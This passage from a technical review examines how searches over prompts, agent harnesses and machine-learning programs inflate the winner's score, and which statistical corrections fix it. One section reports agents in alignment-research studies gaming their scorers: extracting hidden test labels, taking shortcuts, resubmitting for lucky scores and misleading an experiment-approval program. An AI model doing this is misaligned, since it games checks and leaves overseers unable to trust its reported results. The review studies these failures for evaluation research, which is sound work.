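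Hu and Tang also tested two existing programs that search for better prompts. GEPA revises instructions based on failures on training questions and returns the version with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 writes a set of instructions, then searches among them using Bayesian optimization, which uses earlier scores to choose the next combination to try. In both tests, Qwen3.5-4B did the tasks and the larger Qwen3.8-27B wrote the instructions. The table compares the gains in validation and held-out scores, in percentage points averaged over five runs.

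| Optimizer and task | Reported, 16 questions | Real | Reported, 256 questions | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEPA, TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 | 15.9 | 18.9 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| GEPA, GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| GEPA, TREC, strong start | 25.0 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| GEPA, Banking77, strong start | 25.0 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

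These figures show how misleading GEPA's validation scores would be to someone without a separate test set. They do not mean that GEPA's published results are wrong, because its developers reported accuracy on separate test sets.

Part of the overstatement does not come from selection. On TREC with 16 questions, GEPA overstated its gain by 19.6 points. The returned program's inflation accounts for 14.1 of these, and the other 5.5 arose because the starting program happened to score lower on the validation questions than on the held-out ones. On Banking77 the starting program happened to score 7.0 points higher on the validation questions. This offset part of the returned program's 24.6-point inflation, so the gain was overstated by 17.6 points.

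GEPA's real gains did not grow with the validation set. The runs in the first three rows had a fixed budget of 1,000 scored answers, which a large validation set used up quickly. With 256 questions, GEPA had found only three candidates when the budget ran out. When Hu and Tang extended the TREC runs to 2,250 scored answers, the 16-question runs produced a pool of 91 programs and the 256-question runs a pool of 9, yet the real gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. The small set gave noisier scores, which made each choice worse, but it allowed many more attempts.

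MIPROv2 chose from essentially the same instructions with either validation set. On TREC, its real gain was twice as large with the larger set, and it did better with that set in all five runs. The larger set required sixteen times as many scored answers. With 16 questions, ties were common. In three of the ten runs, six to nine candidates shared the top score, and MIPROv2 returned the starting instruction, which it had scored first.

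The formula for fixed candidates overpredicted the overstatement for MIPROv2 with 16 questions, predicting 9.0 and 7.7 points when the measured values were 5.5 and 6.6. For GEPA, it underpredicted wherever the overstatement was large. The measured values were 1.1 to 1.4 times the prediction at 1,000 scored answers and 1.5 to 1.9 times the prediction in the longer runs with 16 questions. Adaptive overfitting, added to the noise, could explain this difference, because GEPA builds new programs from ancestors that did well on the validation questions, while MIPROv2's instructions do not depend on those questions. The evidence is only suggestive. In the longer TREC runs, the measured overstatement was 26.5 points against a prediction of 14.1, but its standard error was almost 7 points.

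### Agents that write machine-learning programs

Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues studied larger searches in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025). Their agents spent 24 hours on each of 22 old Kaggle contests from MLE-bench, drafting, repairing and improving programs that train models. An agent usually scored a program by five-fold cross-validation, in which the program trains a model on four fifths of the data, tests it on the remaining fifth, and repeats this so that each fifth is used for testing once. The agent then submitted the program with the highest validation score. The researchers measured success by the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won a Kaggle medal.

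In an existing system called AIDE, the medal rate implied by the validation scores kept rising for the full 24 hours, but the rate on the real test data levelled off and then fell slightly.

Toledo and colleagues estimated how much medal rates would have risen if the final program from each finished search had been chosen by its test score. The paper's introduction gives an increase of 9 to 13 points, while its results section gives 9 to 11.6. This is a large loss, since the best agents won medals in just under half of their attempts. It probably overstates the shortfall, however, because the same test scores were used both to choose the program and to determine whether it won a medal.

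Most of the harm came from choosing the final program by validation score. For two of the four agents, which used tree search and an evolutionary algorithm, using test scores throughout the search brought no further improvement over using them only for the final choice. For the other two, which always built on the current best program, making only the final choice by test score closed more than 60% of the gap. The best program was also usually near the top of the validation ranking. Counting the best of the top three programs, instead of only the first, raised the medal rate by about 10 points.

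Toledo and colleagues describe the gap as overfitting, but these results alone do not show whether the agents had fitted the validation data or had chosen programs that scored well by chance. Some of the same researchers later studied this question with a new system.

### Was it noise or overfitting?

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) suspected that the earlier scores were unreliable because each agent had evaluated its own programs. Agents chose their own data splits, which could inflate scores by chance, and bugs in their evaluation code could produce false scores. In one case, a bug gave perfect validation scores whatever the data, which ruined the rest of the search because no correctly scored program could beat them.

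The new system uses the same split of the labelled data for every program. Agents can train on 80% of the data. A separate program scores their work on another 10%, whose labels they never see, and these scores guide the search. The system uses the last 10% only to choose the final program.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 Kaggle contests. They measured success by percentile rank, the share of human competitors that the agent would have beaten. With the new evaluation, the average rank was 71.8 after 24 hours and 76.0 after 72. With self-reported scores, it was 56.8 and 56.3, so two more days of search brought no improvement. By these averages, the new evaluation added 15.0 points at 24 hours and 19.7 at 72, although the paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4.

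They then checked for adaptive overfitting by choosing the final program once by the scores that had guided the search and once by scores on the untouched 10%. The results were almost the same. When they chose by the search scores, performance on the test data also kept rising over 72 hours. They conclude that evaluation noise had caused the earlier decline and that the agents had not memorised the data.

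The second half of this conclusion is well supported for searches of this length. If the agents had badly overfitted the search data, selecting programs on the untouched data should have produced noticeably better ones. But scores can be inflated even when test performance rises. In Hu and Tang's TREC runs, the instructions improved while their scores were 17 points too high.

The first half is less certain because "noise" covers several problems. The new evaluation fixed the data split, hid the labels, moved the scoring out of the agents' control and separated the final choice from the search, all at once. The improvement could be due to less random variation, fewer bugs or preventing agents from gaming their own scores. Adding one safeguard at a time would show which mattered. Hambardzumyan and colleagues also expect that true overfitting could become a problem when agents have more computing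 power.

### Repeated tries and deliberate exploitation

Anthropic published two studies in 2026 in which AI agents did research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as intended. Both show what capable agents do when they can score their work many times.

In the April study *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents the open problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score was the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model did no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it did as well as if trained on correct labels. Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23 on a data set of preferences between chat answers. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

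The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this essentially turned their test set into a validation set. The score of 0.97 therefore comes from the same data used to select the winning method. It probably reflects a large real improvement, but also an unknown amount of inflation.

Some agents trained the same method from different random starting points, called seeds, and kept the highest-scoring model. This selects on noise, though it may also find a better model, because training runs differ in quality. It does not improve the method itself. In an extreme case, an agent used the model from the best seed to train the next generation of models and repeated the process. Earlier scores then influenced the new models, which can lead to adaptive overfitting.

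Other behaviour was plain exploitation. Some agents used the scoring service to learn about hidden test labels, and others solved the mathematics and coding tasks through shortcuts that did not use the weak teacher. Wen and colleagues had predicted none of this. They report that limiting submissions helped only if the limit was very strict, around ten for hundreds of hours of work.

The August study had stronger safeguards. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, asked Claude Opus 4.8 agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and flattery. They gave each test a separate role:

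- Three to five benchmarks per behaviour provided the score that the agents tried to raise.
- General tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following disqualified methods that damaged the model's abilities.
- A held-out benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement carried over.
- Petri, an automated audit that draws a model into conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, served as a final test.

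The agents submitted trained models and never saw the test questions. For each behaviour they tried between 44 and 221 methods, and the best one closed between 26% and 96% of the distance to a perfect score. Chen and colleagues note that this kind of figure is biased upwards because it is the best of about 150 noisy results. If all 150 methods were equally good and their errors were independent, the top score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high.

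Afterwards, an AI monitor searched the records of all 1,601 attempts for cheating. Chen and colleagues excluded 39 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score from the noisy scorer. The rest mostly involved imitating a benchmark's format in the training data or misleading the program that approved experiments.

Resubmitting the same model deliberately exploits the scorer, but any false gain comes from noise. The best of five scores for the same model is 1.16 standard errors too high on average. Only one of the 39 cheating attempts reached the top three for its behaviour, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked well, so removing the cheats changed little. The selection bias from about 150 honest attempts is larger than the bias from a few repeats, and a monitor for cheating would not remove it. The 2.4% figure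 also counts only the cheating that the monitor detected.

### When the new test is different

The best method in the August study beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten behaviours. If the methods had no real effect and each result were an independent coin toss, this would happen about once in a thousand tries, so the results are strong evidence of real gains. They cannot show how inflated the original scores were, because the held-out benchmarks measure the behaviours differently, so any difference between the original and held-out scores combines inflation with distribution shift.

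For the Petri audits, Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each behaviour and picked the one with the highest held-out score. They point out that this made the held-out benchmark a validation set for that choice, while the audit remained a clean test. The chosen methods beat the untrained model on almost every behaviour and conversation length, and they kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

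In a later experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, trying more than 50 solutions and selecting among them by their scores on the Petri audit. The selected solution closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The 65% is probably somewhat too high because it comes from the same audit that Sonnet 5 used to select the solution.

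Searching on a single benchmark did not produce a method that carried over to the held-out benchmark. More questions of the same type would not have solved this, because they would have rewarded the same narrow improvement. Using several different benchmarks made the search less dependent on any one of them.

In the April study, Wen and colleagues applied two methods from the chat data to mathematics and coding, allowing changes only to the methods' settings. The best method worked on both, while the other worked on mathematics but failed on coding. The method that failed relied on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code. No number of held-out chat questions would have revealed this weakness, because it came from distribution shift.

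One method also failed to transfer to Anthropic's production systems. It scored 0.78 in the original setting, but when Wen and colleagues used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the held-out result by only 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect the signal they drew from the larger model's own preferences was too weak, and they tried only one simple way of drawing it. The result is weak evidence of whether the original score was inflated, because the model, the data and the training system all changed.

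Economic forecasting has a similar difficulty, because the future may differ from the past. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) let a coding agent search for rules for combining 23 experts' forecasts of euro-area economic growth. Three independent searches made 661 attempts in total. Each search kept the rule with the smallest error over 65 quarterly forecasts up to the end of 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had finished, then scored the winning rules on that data once.

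The table gives each rule's error relative to a simple average of the experts' forecasts. Values below 1 are better than the average.

| Search | Search period | 2017–2025 | 2017–2025 without 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 | 0.861 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 | 1.165 |

Two of the three rules still beat the simple average, and both also beat the best methods from the original study. The first rule seems to have lost accuracy because of distribution shift, since its advantage was almost unchanged once Shin left out the first year of the pandemic. The second lost about half of its advantage even without that year, and the third did worse than the simple average. Inflated scores in the search period, changes in the economy, or both could explain these two results.

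The evidence is weak because the later period contains only 36 quarters. None of the three rules was significantly better than the simple average, even at the 10% level. Shin also warns that the language model may have learned about events after 2016 during training, in which case the later data were not completely new to it.

The agents' written instructions told them to tune one forecasting method and not to combine it with others, but all three searches departed from these instructions. The third search, whose rule failed, stayed closest to the assigned method. These departures did not corrupt the scores, because the agents could edit only the forecasting script and a fixed program calculated the errors.

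### Gains from extra attempts

A search can also appear to improve an agent when it has only given the agent more chances to succeed. Wang, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (July 2026). A harness is everything around the language model, including its prompts, tools, memory and control code. Harness evolution searches for a better one by running the agent on many tasks, studying the failures and revising the harness. Wang and colleagues compared harness evolution with simpler uses of the same budget, such as letting the agent try each task five times with the original harness.

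The experiments used Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks, and three models from Anthropic and OpenAI. When the methods could check solutions with the tasks' own tests, on the first attempt the original harness solved an average of 67.6% of the tasks and the evolved harness 69.7%. With five independent attempts, the original harness solved 82.0%. Without the tests, the agent had to choose among its own five attempts. This raised its result from 68.2% to 72.3%, while the evolved harness reached 67.4%.

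Wang and colleagues then evolved a harness on 45 tasks, chose the version that did best on another 10, and tested it on the remaining 34. Averaged over the three models, the chosen version solved 63.2% of these 34 tasks, the same as the original harness. They conclude that harness evolution severely overfits the tasks used in the search.

The evidence for overfitting is weaker than this suggests. Even on the tasks used in the search, the evolved harness scored only 2.1 points higher on the first attempt, so there was little gain that could fail to carry over to new tasks. The held-out test used two runs of 34 tasks for each model, and no model's result changed by more than about one success in 68 attempts. Such a small test could easily miss a real improvement of a few points. The comparison with repeated attempts is more convincing evidence, but of a different mistake. The agent does solve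 more tasks when it gets five tries and a reliable check, but the improvement comes from the extra tries rather than a better design.

Other recent audits also cast doubt on reported gains. According to Hu and Tang, *Phantom Gains* (2026) shows that apparent improvements from self-training can be artifacts of the evaluation, and *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026) is one of several studies that document fragile or unreplicated gains. The subtitle of the second paper lists variance, task order and underspecification.

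Harness evolution did better on long games. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of visual games whose rules the player has to discover, Wang and colleagues let the agent revise its harness separately for each of 25 games. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 77.5 this way, compared with 43.3 for repeated attempts under a fixed harness with the same budget. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 38.2, compared with 21.1. The agents wrote their own tools, for example to compare successive frames of a game. The improvement was smaller on five strategy and simulation games from another benchmark, at 6.4 points for Claude and 3.9 for GPT-5.4.

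The goal was to do well in the game being played, and the score measures what the agent achieved there, so these results do not show that a harness evolved for one game would help with another. Selection bias would matter again if somebody took the harness with the highest score and expected it to do equally well in a new game.

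## How can the winner's true performance be estimated after the search?

The simplest way to estimate the winner's true performance is to test it on questions the search didn't use. Hu and Tang measured the benefit by estimating how much each search's current instruction had improved on the starting one after 19 rounds, then comparing the estimates with the gain on 300 held-out questions. In the 151 runs that selected on 16 questions, the search's own scores overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average. Scoring only the starting and current instructions on 64 unused questions removed this bias and cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. The table gives the root-mean-square errors in points.

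| Estimate of the gain | 16 selection questions | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search's own scores | 15.5 | 9.0 | 4.7 |
| Own scores, shrunk | 10.7 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| 16 unused questions | 10.7 | 11.9 | 12.3 |
| 64 unused questions | 5.7 | 6.3 | 6.7 |
| 128 unused questions | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.1 |

An audit on unused questions has no selection bias but still has ordinary noise. With 256 selection questions, the search's own scores were more accurate than a 64-question audit because there was little inflation to remove. The 300 reference questions also add some noise. Without that noise, the 64-question audit's error would be about 5.2 points, almost as large as the 6.2-point average true gain in the runs with 16 selection questions. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting gains of a few points would take a few hundred questions.

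The audit needed 128 extra answers from the model, a tenth of the 1,280 that the search used to score candidates. But it needed 64 labeled questions, four times as many as the search had for selection. When runs selected on 64 questions instead of 16, the average true gain rose from 6.2 points to 9.6. A team with few labels therefore has to choose between using them to find a better agent and using them to measure how good its agent is.

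An audit needs many more labels when the labels are weak. In the running example, comparing the winner with the starting agent with a standard error of 5.7 points would take about 830 fresh complementary labels, or 150 ordinary ones, if the two agents' errors are independent. Fresh questions also remove only the effect of luck, so an overseer that favours the winner's style will still favour it in the audit.

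### Choosing again on the audit set

An audit score is unbiased only if the team would report it whatever it turned out to be. Picking the best of several finalists by their audit scores brings back the inflation, and so does deploying a single winner only if it beats the starting agent in the audit. With 88 fresh weak labels, a winner that is truly 4 points better would show an average gain of about 15 points across the audits it passed. The team would need a third set of questions to estimate the gain without bias.

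Cross-fitting avoids the need for new labels if the candidates existed before anyone drew the questions. It splits the selection set in half, picks a winner on each half, scores that winner on the other half and averages the two results. With 88 weak labels and true accuracies that vary by s = 5 points, the cross-fitted score would average 47.8%, while the agent with the highest score on all 88 questions has an average true accuracy of 48.8%. The cross-fitted score is slightly lower because choosing a winner on 44 questions is less reliable than choosing on 88. The estimate's standard error is about 12 points, similar to that of an audit on 88 fresh labels. If the designer wrote later candidates after seeing scores on all 88 questions, both halves influenced those candidates and cross-fitting cannot remove the inflation.

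### Shrinking the score towards the average

The shrinkage formula derived earlier can also serve as a correction. If the winner scores 72%, the candidates average μ = 45% and the shrinkage factor h² is 0.14, its estimated true accuracy is

45 + 0.14 × (72 − 45) = 49%.

The typical error of this estimate is s√(1 − h²), or 4.6 points, compared with about 12 points for an audit on 88 fresh weak labels. If the assumptions are right, the best combination of the two estimates gives the audit only about 12% of the weight. Shrinkage is therefore much more precise when labels are weak, but it depends on knowing μ and s.

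Empirical Bayes methods estimate both μ and s² from the scores. The average of the 30 scores gives μ to within a few points. The usual estimate of s² is the variance of the scores minus the part due to noise, e². With weak labels this estimate is very unreliable, because noise makes up 86% of the variance. In nearly a third of searches, the 30 scores would vary less than expected from noise alone. The estimate of s² would then be zero or negative, and the formula would assign every candidate the same accuracy. With an answer key, this would happen in about 2% of searches. Berman and colleagues also warn that the method is unreliable when there are few options.

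If a search reports gains over an incumbent, the correction also has to allow for the incumbent's luck. Hu and Tang derive the expected true gain of a candidate whose measured gain is g, when the m candidates' measured gains average ḡ:

μ + h_w²(g − ḡ) + s²/(σ_w² + m e_c²) × (ḡ − μ).

Here μ is the average true gain of new candidates, e_c is the standard deviation of the error they all share, and the other symbols are as before. The second term shrinks the candidate's lead over the other candidates. The third shrinks the whole group's lead over the incumbent, much more strongly. If 30 new candidates beat the incumbent by 15 points on average when past experience suggests no average gain, the incumbent's score was probably low by chance. In the running example, the third term adds less than 0.1 of those 15 points to the estimated gain.

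Shrinkage worked well on average but poorly in particular cases. When Hu and Tang shrank each accepted gain using only the search's own records, the average overstatement with 16 selection questions fell from 10.8 to 0.7 points. But the typical error was still 10.7 points, and the average error ranged from −8.5 to +5.8 points depending on the model and task. On TREC the correction removed too much, because the first rewrites brought large real gains. On the other two tasks it removed too little, because accumulated luck on the reused questions affected all the candidates' gains together.

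### Tweedie's formula

Linear shrinkage assumes that true accuracies follow a normal distribution. Tweedie's formula, which Bradley Efron applied to selection bias in a 2011 article, drops this assumption. It needs only normal errors with a known standard error e and the density f of the candidates' scores:

E[A | X = x] = x + e² f′(x)/f(x).

To derive the formula, let g(a) be the density of true accuracies and φ_e the density of the errors. Then f(x) is the integral of g(a)φ_e(x − a) over a. Differentiating with respect to x multiplies the integrand by (a − x)/e², so f′(x) = f(x)(E[A | X = x] − x)/e². Solving for E[A | X = x] gives the formula.

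The correction depends on how quickly scores become rarer around x. The faster they do, the more likely it is that a score of x is a lucky result from a weaker candidate. When f is normal, the formula reduces to linear shrinkage.

Linear shrinkage and Tweedie's formula can give very different estimates when one candidate stands out. In the earlier example with 29 candidates at 44% and one at 72%, suppose the winner scores 90% and every score has a standard error of 12.4 points. Linear shrinkage puts the winner's true accuracy at 51%. Tweedie's formula, using the correct density f, gives 70%, because a score of 90% almost certainly comes from the one good agent. In practice, f has to be estimated, and 30 scores provide very little information about its slope near the highest score, which is the slope used to correct the winner's score.

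### Does a Bayesian need to correct for selection?

Many Bayesian statisticians hold that a correct posterior distribution needs no further adjustment for selection. They argue that the posterior already accounts for all the scores, and the scores determine which candidate won. Learning that candidate 17 won therefore adds no information, so the estimate of its accuracy should stay the same.

This is true, but the correction then has to come from the prior, the distribution of true accuracies assumed before the test. Under a flat prior, which treats every accuracy as equally plausible, the posterior mean is the raw score. A Bayesian with this prior would make no adjustment and would overstate the accuracy of the top scorer among 30 equally accurate agents by 25 points on average. Under the correct prior, the posterior already includes the adjustment because it shrinks every candidate's score,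 including the losers'.

Smaller mistakes matter too. In the running example, assuming s = 10 points when the real value is 5 raises h² from 0.14 to 0.39 and the winner's estimated accuracy from 49% to 56%. The choice of prior matters most for the selected candidate, and the same mistake hardly changes the estimate for a typical candidate with a score near 45%.

Adaptive reuse of the same questions also makes estimation harder, because a correct posterior would have to include how the designer used earlier results on them. An agent that has copied the answers to failed questions can score 100% without being any better, and a statistical model that treats the error in its score as independent of earlier results will overrate it. A Bayesian analysis could in principle include this process, but nobody can reliably model what a language model learns from a list of failures.

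### Confidence intervals for all candidates at once

An ordinary 95% confidence interval in the running example is the score plus or minus 24 points. It contains the true accuracy in 95% of tests if the agent was chosen in advance. If the agent is instead the highest-scoring of 30 equally good agents with independent errors, the interval contains its true accuracy only 47% of the time, because the highest of 30 errors often exceeds 24 points.

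*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the same decline in simulations with 500 questions. Coverage fell from 95.7% to 49.3% as the number of equally good candidates rose from 1 to 50. With 50 candidates, every interval that missed the true value lay entirely above it. The intervals were wide enough for the spread of the winner's scores, but they were centred too high.

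A selection-adjusted interval keeps its stated coverage even when the candidate was chosen for its high score. The oldest method, the Bonferroni correction, applies the union bound described earlier. It divides the permitted 5% error equally among the 30 candidates, which widens each interval to plus or minus 39 points with weak labels. The intervals hold for all the candidates at once, so they remain valid even if a team looks at all the scores and deploys the third-best agent because it is cheaper. But with intervals this wide, a winner that scores 72% could have a true accuracy anywhere from 33% to 100%.

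Most of the protection goes to candidates that nobody plans to deploy. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, reduce this waste with a method they call the zoom correction. A candidate that is clearly worse than the best is unlikely to win, so the interval needs less protection against its errors. To decide whether the winner's true accuracy could be t, the method does the following:

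1. It supposes that the other candidates are as good as the data plausibly allow, but no better than t.
2. It gives each candidate an error allowance, which is either a common radius r or half the candidate's distance below t, whichever is larger.
3. It finds the smallest r for which the chance that any error exceeds its allowance is at most 5%.
4. It keeps t in the interval if the winner's score is within r of t.

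The interval is never wider than the simultaneous one, and it approaches the ordinary interval when the winner is far ahead. An earlier method, locally simultaneous inference, also focuses on plausible winners, but it uses part of the permitted error to identify them, so its interval is always wider than the ordinary one.

The zoom correction helps little when scores are as noisy as those in the running example. Its formulas give a losing candidate a larger allowance at the interval's lower end only if the candidate trails the winner by more than four times the radius. With weak labels, this threshold is 4 × 39 = 156 points, so the lower end stays at 33%. On a test with 10,000 questions, an answer key and agents with 90% accuracy, the threshold is less than 4 points, and the method could safely discount many losers. Knowing how the candidates' errors are correlated would allow a smaller radius,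 but complementary labels leave little correlation to use.

### Intervals that depend on who won

The guarantees so far average over all possible winners, so coverage can still be very poor for a particular winner. Suppose one of the 30 candidates has a true accuracy of 20% and the best of the others scores 67%. The weak candidate can win only by scoring more than 67%, and its Bonferroni interval would then start above 28%, which excludes its true accuracy. The method is still valid on average because such a candidate almost never wins.

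According to Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, an average guarantee is enough for a question about whichever candidate wins. But a claim about drug A, made because drug A won the trial, needs an interval that is right in 95% of the trials that drug A wins. Most candidates in an agent search are anonymous drafts, so the average guarantee will often be enough. The stronger guarantee matters more if the winner is a named product or a particular design that somebody wants to recommend.

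The standard conditional method accounts for the fact that the winner's score must be higher than the runner-up's. If the errors are normal and independent, the winner's score follows a normal distribution truncated below the runner-up's score. The method's confidence interval contains every true accuracy for which the observed score would not be unusually high or low under this distribution.

When the winner's lead is small, its score is consistent with almost any low true accuracy under the truncated distribution. A poor agent that won would probably score just above the cut-off, so such a score doesn't rule out a very poor agent. Zrnic and Fithian cite a proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that confidence intervals based on this distribution have infinite expected length.

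"Inference on Winners" (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) proposed a hybrid that prevents such extremes. It first builds very cautious simultaneous intervals for all the candidates, using a small part of the permitted error. It then applies the conditional method, but considers only values inside the winner's simultaneous interval. The table shows both methods for a winner with a score of 72% and a standard error of 12.4 points. The hybrid uses a tenth of the permitted error for the first step.

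| Lead over the runner-up | Conditional interval | Hybrid interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | −493% to 83% | 25% to 84% |
| 5 points | −42% to 94% | 26% to 94% |
| 10 points | 13% to 96% | 27% to 96% |
| 20 points | 39% to 96% | 38% to 97% |
| 40 points | 47% to 96% | 47% to 97% |

The average lead in the running example is about 6 points, so the conditional interval would usually extend below zero. The hybrid interval avoids this, but for leads of up to 10 points its lower end is below Bonferroni's 33%. It improves on Bonferroni only at the upper end, which matters less to someone worried that the winner is overrated.

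The hybrid also gives up the conditional guarantee. Its 95% coverage is guaranteed only on average over winners, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. In that paper's simulations, the hybrid produced narrower intervals than locally simultaneous inference in every setting. Berman and colleagues found it stable but too cautious. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a version for people who need only a lower limit. This version uses the whole first-step allowance on lower limits, so none is used to guard against a winner that is better than it looks.

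### Choosing the winner partly at random

Bakshi and colleagues get shorter conditional intervals by randomizing the selection, so that a candidate's chance of being selected rises with its score but is never exactly zero or one. The probabilities are proportional to exp(X/(τσ)), where X is a candidate's score, σ is the spread of all the scores and τ is a temperature that sets the amount of randomness. Because these probabilities are known exactly, the method can calculate how selection distorts the winner's score, without the sharp cut-off that makes the standard intervals long.

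In one simulation, the standard conditional intervals were about six times as long as the new ones. The zoom correction's intervals were also longer than the new ones, and they did not reach 95% coverage for the particular candidate that won.

Random selection sometimes rejects the top scorer. Bakshi and colleagues let the user limit the average loss in score, and prove that a temperature of q/ln m keeps it below q times the spread of the scores. With q = 0.5 in the running example, the average loss in score is at most 6.7 points. Only 14% of a lead in score is real, so the expected loss of true accuracy is at most about 0.9 points. Rejecting the top scorer sacrifices less true accuracy when the scores are noisier. But the team has to adopt the method before it selects a winner, and the theory does not cover candidates rewritten after earlier tests on the same questions.

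### SIREN

Zhang and colleagues designed a reporting method, SIREN, specifically for searches over prompts and agent programs. It begins after the search has finished:

1. Freeze a shortlist of the candidates that the search produced.
2. Take a pool of questions that the search did not use, and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score every candidate on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for higher scores.
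4. Score every candidate on the second half and average these scores using the weights.
5. Repeat with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and average the results.

To build the confidence interval, SIREN calculates how much each question contributes to the result, both through the second-half scores and through the weights. It then reweights these contributions at random 2,000 times to measure how much the estimate varies, which takes much less computation than repeating the search. In the simulation with 50 equal candidates, SIREN's intervals had 94.4% coverage, compared with 49.3% for ordinary intervals.

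The main experiments used mathematics and law questions from MMLU-Pro. Zhang and colleagues ran two kinds of prompt search on eleven open language models, each with four budgets, for a total of 176 combinations across the two subjects. They compared SIREN with the naive method, which reports the highest score that any shortlisted candidate gets on the whole pool. The table gives average errors in points, measured against a common reference value.

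| Questions and search method | Highest score | SIREN |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, random search | +3.06 | −0.01 |
| Mathematics, DSPy | +1.43 | −0.05 |
| Law, random search | +1.90 | +0.08 |
| Law, DSPy | +1.01 | −0.20 |

Judged against the same reference, the highest score correctly showed whether the search had improved on the default prompt in 109 of the 176 cases, and SIREN did so in 167.

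### What SIREN estimates

These results make SIREN look better than it is, because the reference value describes SIREN's own weighted mixture. The weights are proportional to exp(score/τ), where scores range from 0 to 1 and the temperature τ is 1, so differences in score barely change the weights. Two candidates with scores of 30% and 20% would get 52.5% and 47.5% of the weight. In the running example, the top scorer would get about 4.3% of the weight, compared with 3.3% if all 30 candidates counted equally. The mixture's true accuracy would be about 45.3%, barely above the average candidate's 45%, while the top scorer's is about 49%.

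With these settings, SIREN therefore estimates the expected performance of a candidate picked almost at random from the shortlist. Part of the "error" of the highest score is the real advantage of deploying the best candidate rather than an average one. Dividing the scores by their spread, as Bakshi and colleagues do, would let a lower temperature concentrate the weight on the top-scoring candidates in any search. But the theory behind SIREN's intervals requires weights that change smoothly with the scores. In a simulation with nearly tied candidates, the intervals' coverage fell to 89.8% when the top scorer got all the weight.

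SIREN's small errors are also less informative than they seem. SIREN splits the table of results ten times, and the reference comes from splitting the same table 100,000 times, so the small errors mainly show that ten splits give nearly the same answer as 100,000.

Zhang and colleagues address the first problem in an appendix, where they compare each method with a target that matches how it chooses. With these targets, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN, and both were right about the default prompt in 165 of 176 cases. So the advantage in the main comparison came almost entirely from the choice of target.

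This second comparison, however, is too favourable to the highest score. It resamples questions from the observed table and uses each selected candidate's average in that table as its true performance. The naive score is the highest average in the same table, so any luck it contains counts as real quality. The 0.22 points therefore measure only how far a repeated choice would fall short of the table's best candidate, and how much the winners' scores were inflated on MMLU-Pro remains unknown.

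Two smaller experiments checked SIREN's estimates against scores on questions used in neither the search nor the estimate. The first repeated the whole search 20 times on law questions. SIREN's estimates averaged 32.7%, and the same mixtures scored 32.0% on the separate questions. In the second, SIREN estimated 35.0%, and the mixture scored 34.7% on 200 new questions. Across ten searches in that experiment, the mixtures averaged 34.4%, and the agents that the search would actually have deployed averaged 35.2%. The difference between the first search's mixture and the average deployed agent had a 95% interval of about −3 to +2 points, which is too wide to show that the mixture's score can stand in for the deployed agent's.

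SIREN is more useful for comparing search methods or budgets than for judging a particular agent. Since it requires a pool of unused questions anyway, a team that has already chosen an agent to deploy can score that agent on the whole pool instead.

### When a correction changes the decision

A correction that treats every candidate alike doesn't change which one is chosen. For example, shrinking 30 equally noisy scores towards their average keeps them in the same order. In simulations with two options, Berman and colleagues compared the raw scores with sample splitting, resampling methods, empirical Bayes and several other methods. They recommend choosing an option by its raw score from all the data, because setting aside data for evaluation makes the choice less accurate.

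Their recommendation for predicting how the chosen option will perform depends on how much the options differ. Cross-fitting had the least bias when differences were absent, small or moderate, and the raw score was good enough when they were large. Methods that did well on one goal often did poorly on another. The running example is close to their case with no differences, since a 5-point gap between agents is about 4% of the standard deviation of a single weakly labelled answer.

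Correcting the winner's score can change the decision when the team compares the winner with something other than the competing candidates. Suppose the team will deploy an agent only if its accuracy is at least 60%. The winner's raw score of 72% meets this threshold, but its shrunk estimate of 49% does not. An audit on 88 fresh weak labels would also usually reject the agent, but would pass it about 18% of the time.

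Deciding whether to replace an existing agent is harder because removing bias usually adds variance. Berman and colleagues warn that a corrected estimate can be so uncertain that a manager rejects a real improvement. In the running example, the winner is on average 3.8 points better than an average candidate. If the existing agent is of average quality, an audit would need about 14,600 complementary labels, or 2,700 ordinary ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting this gain at the usual 5% significance level.

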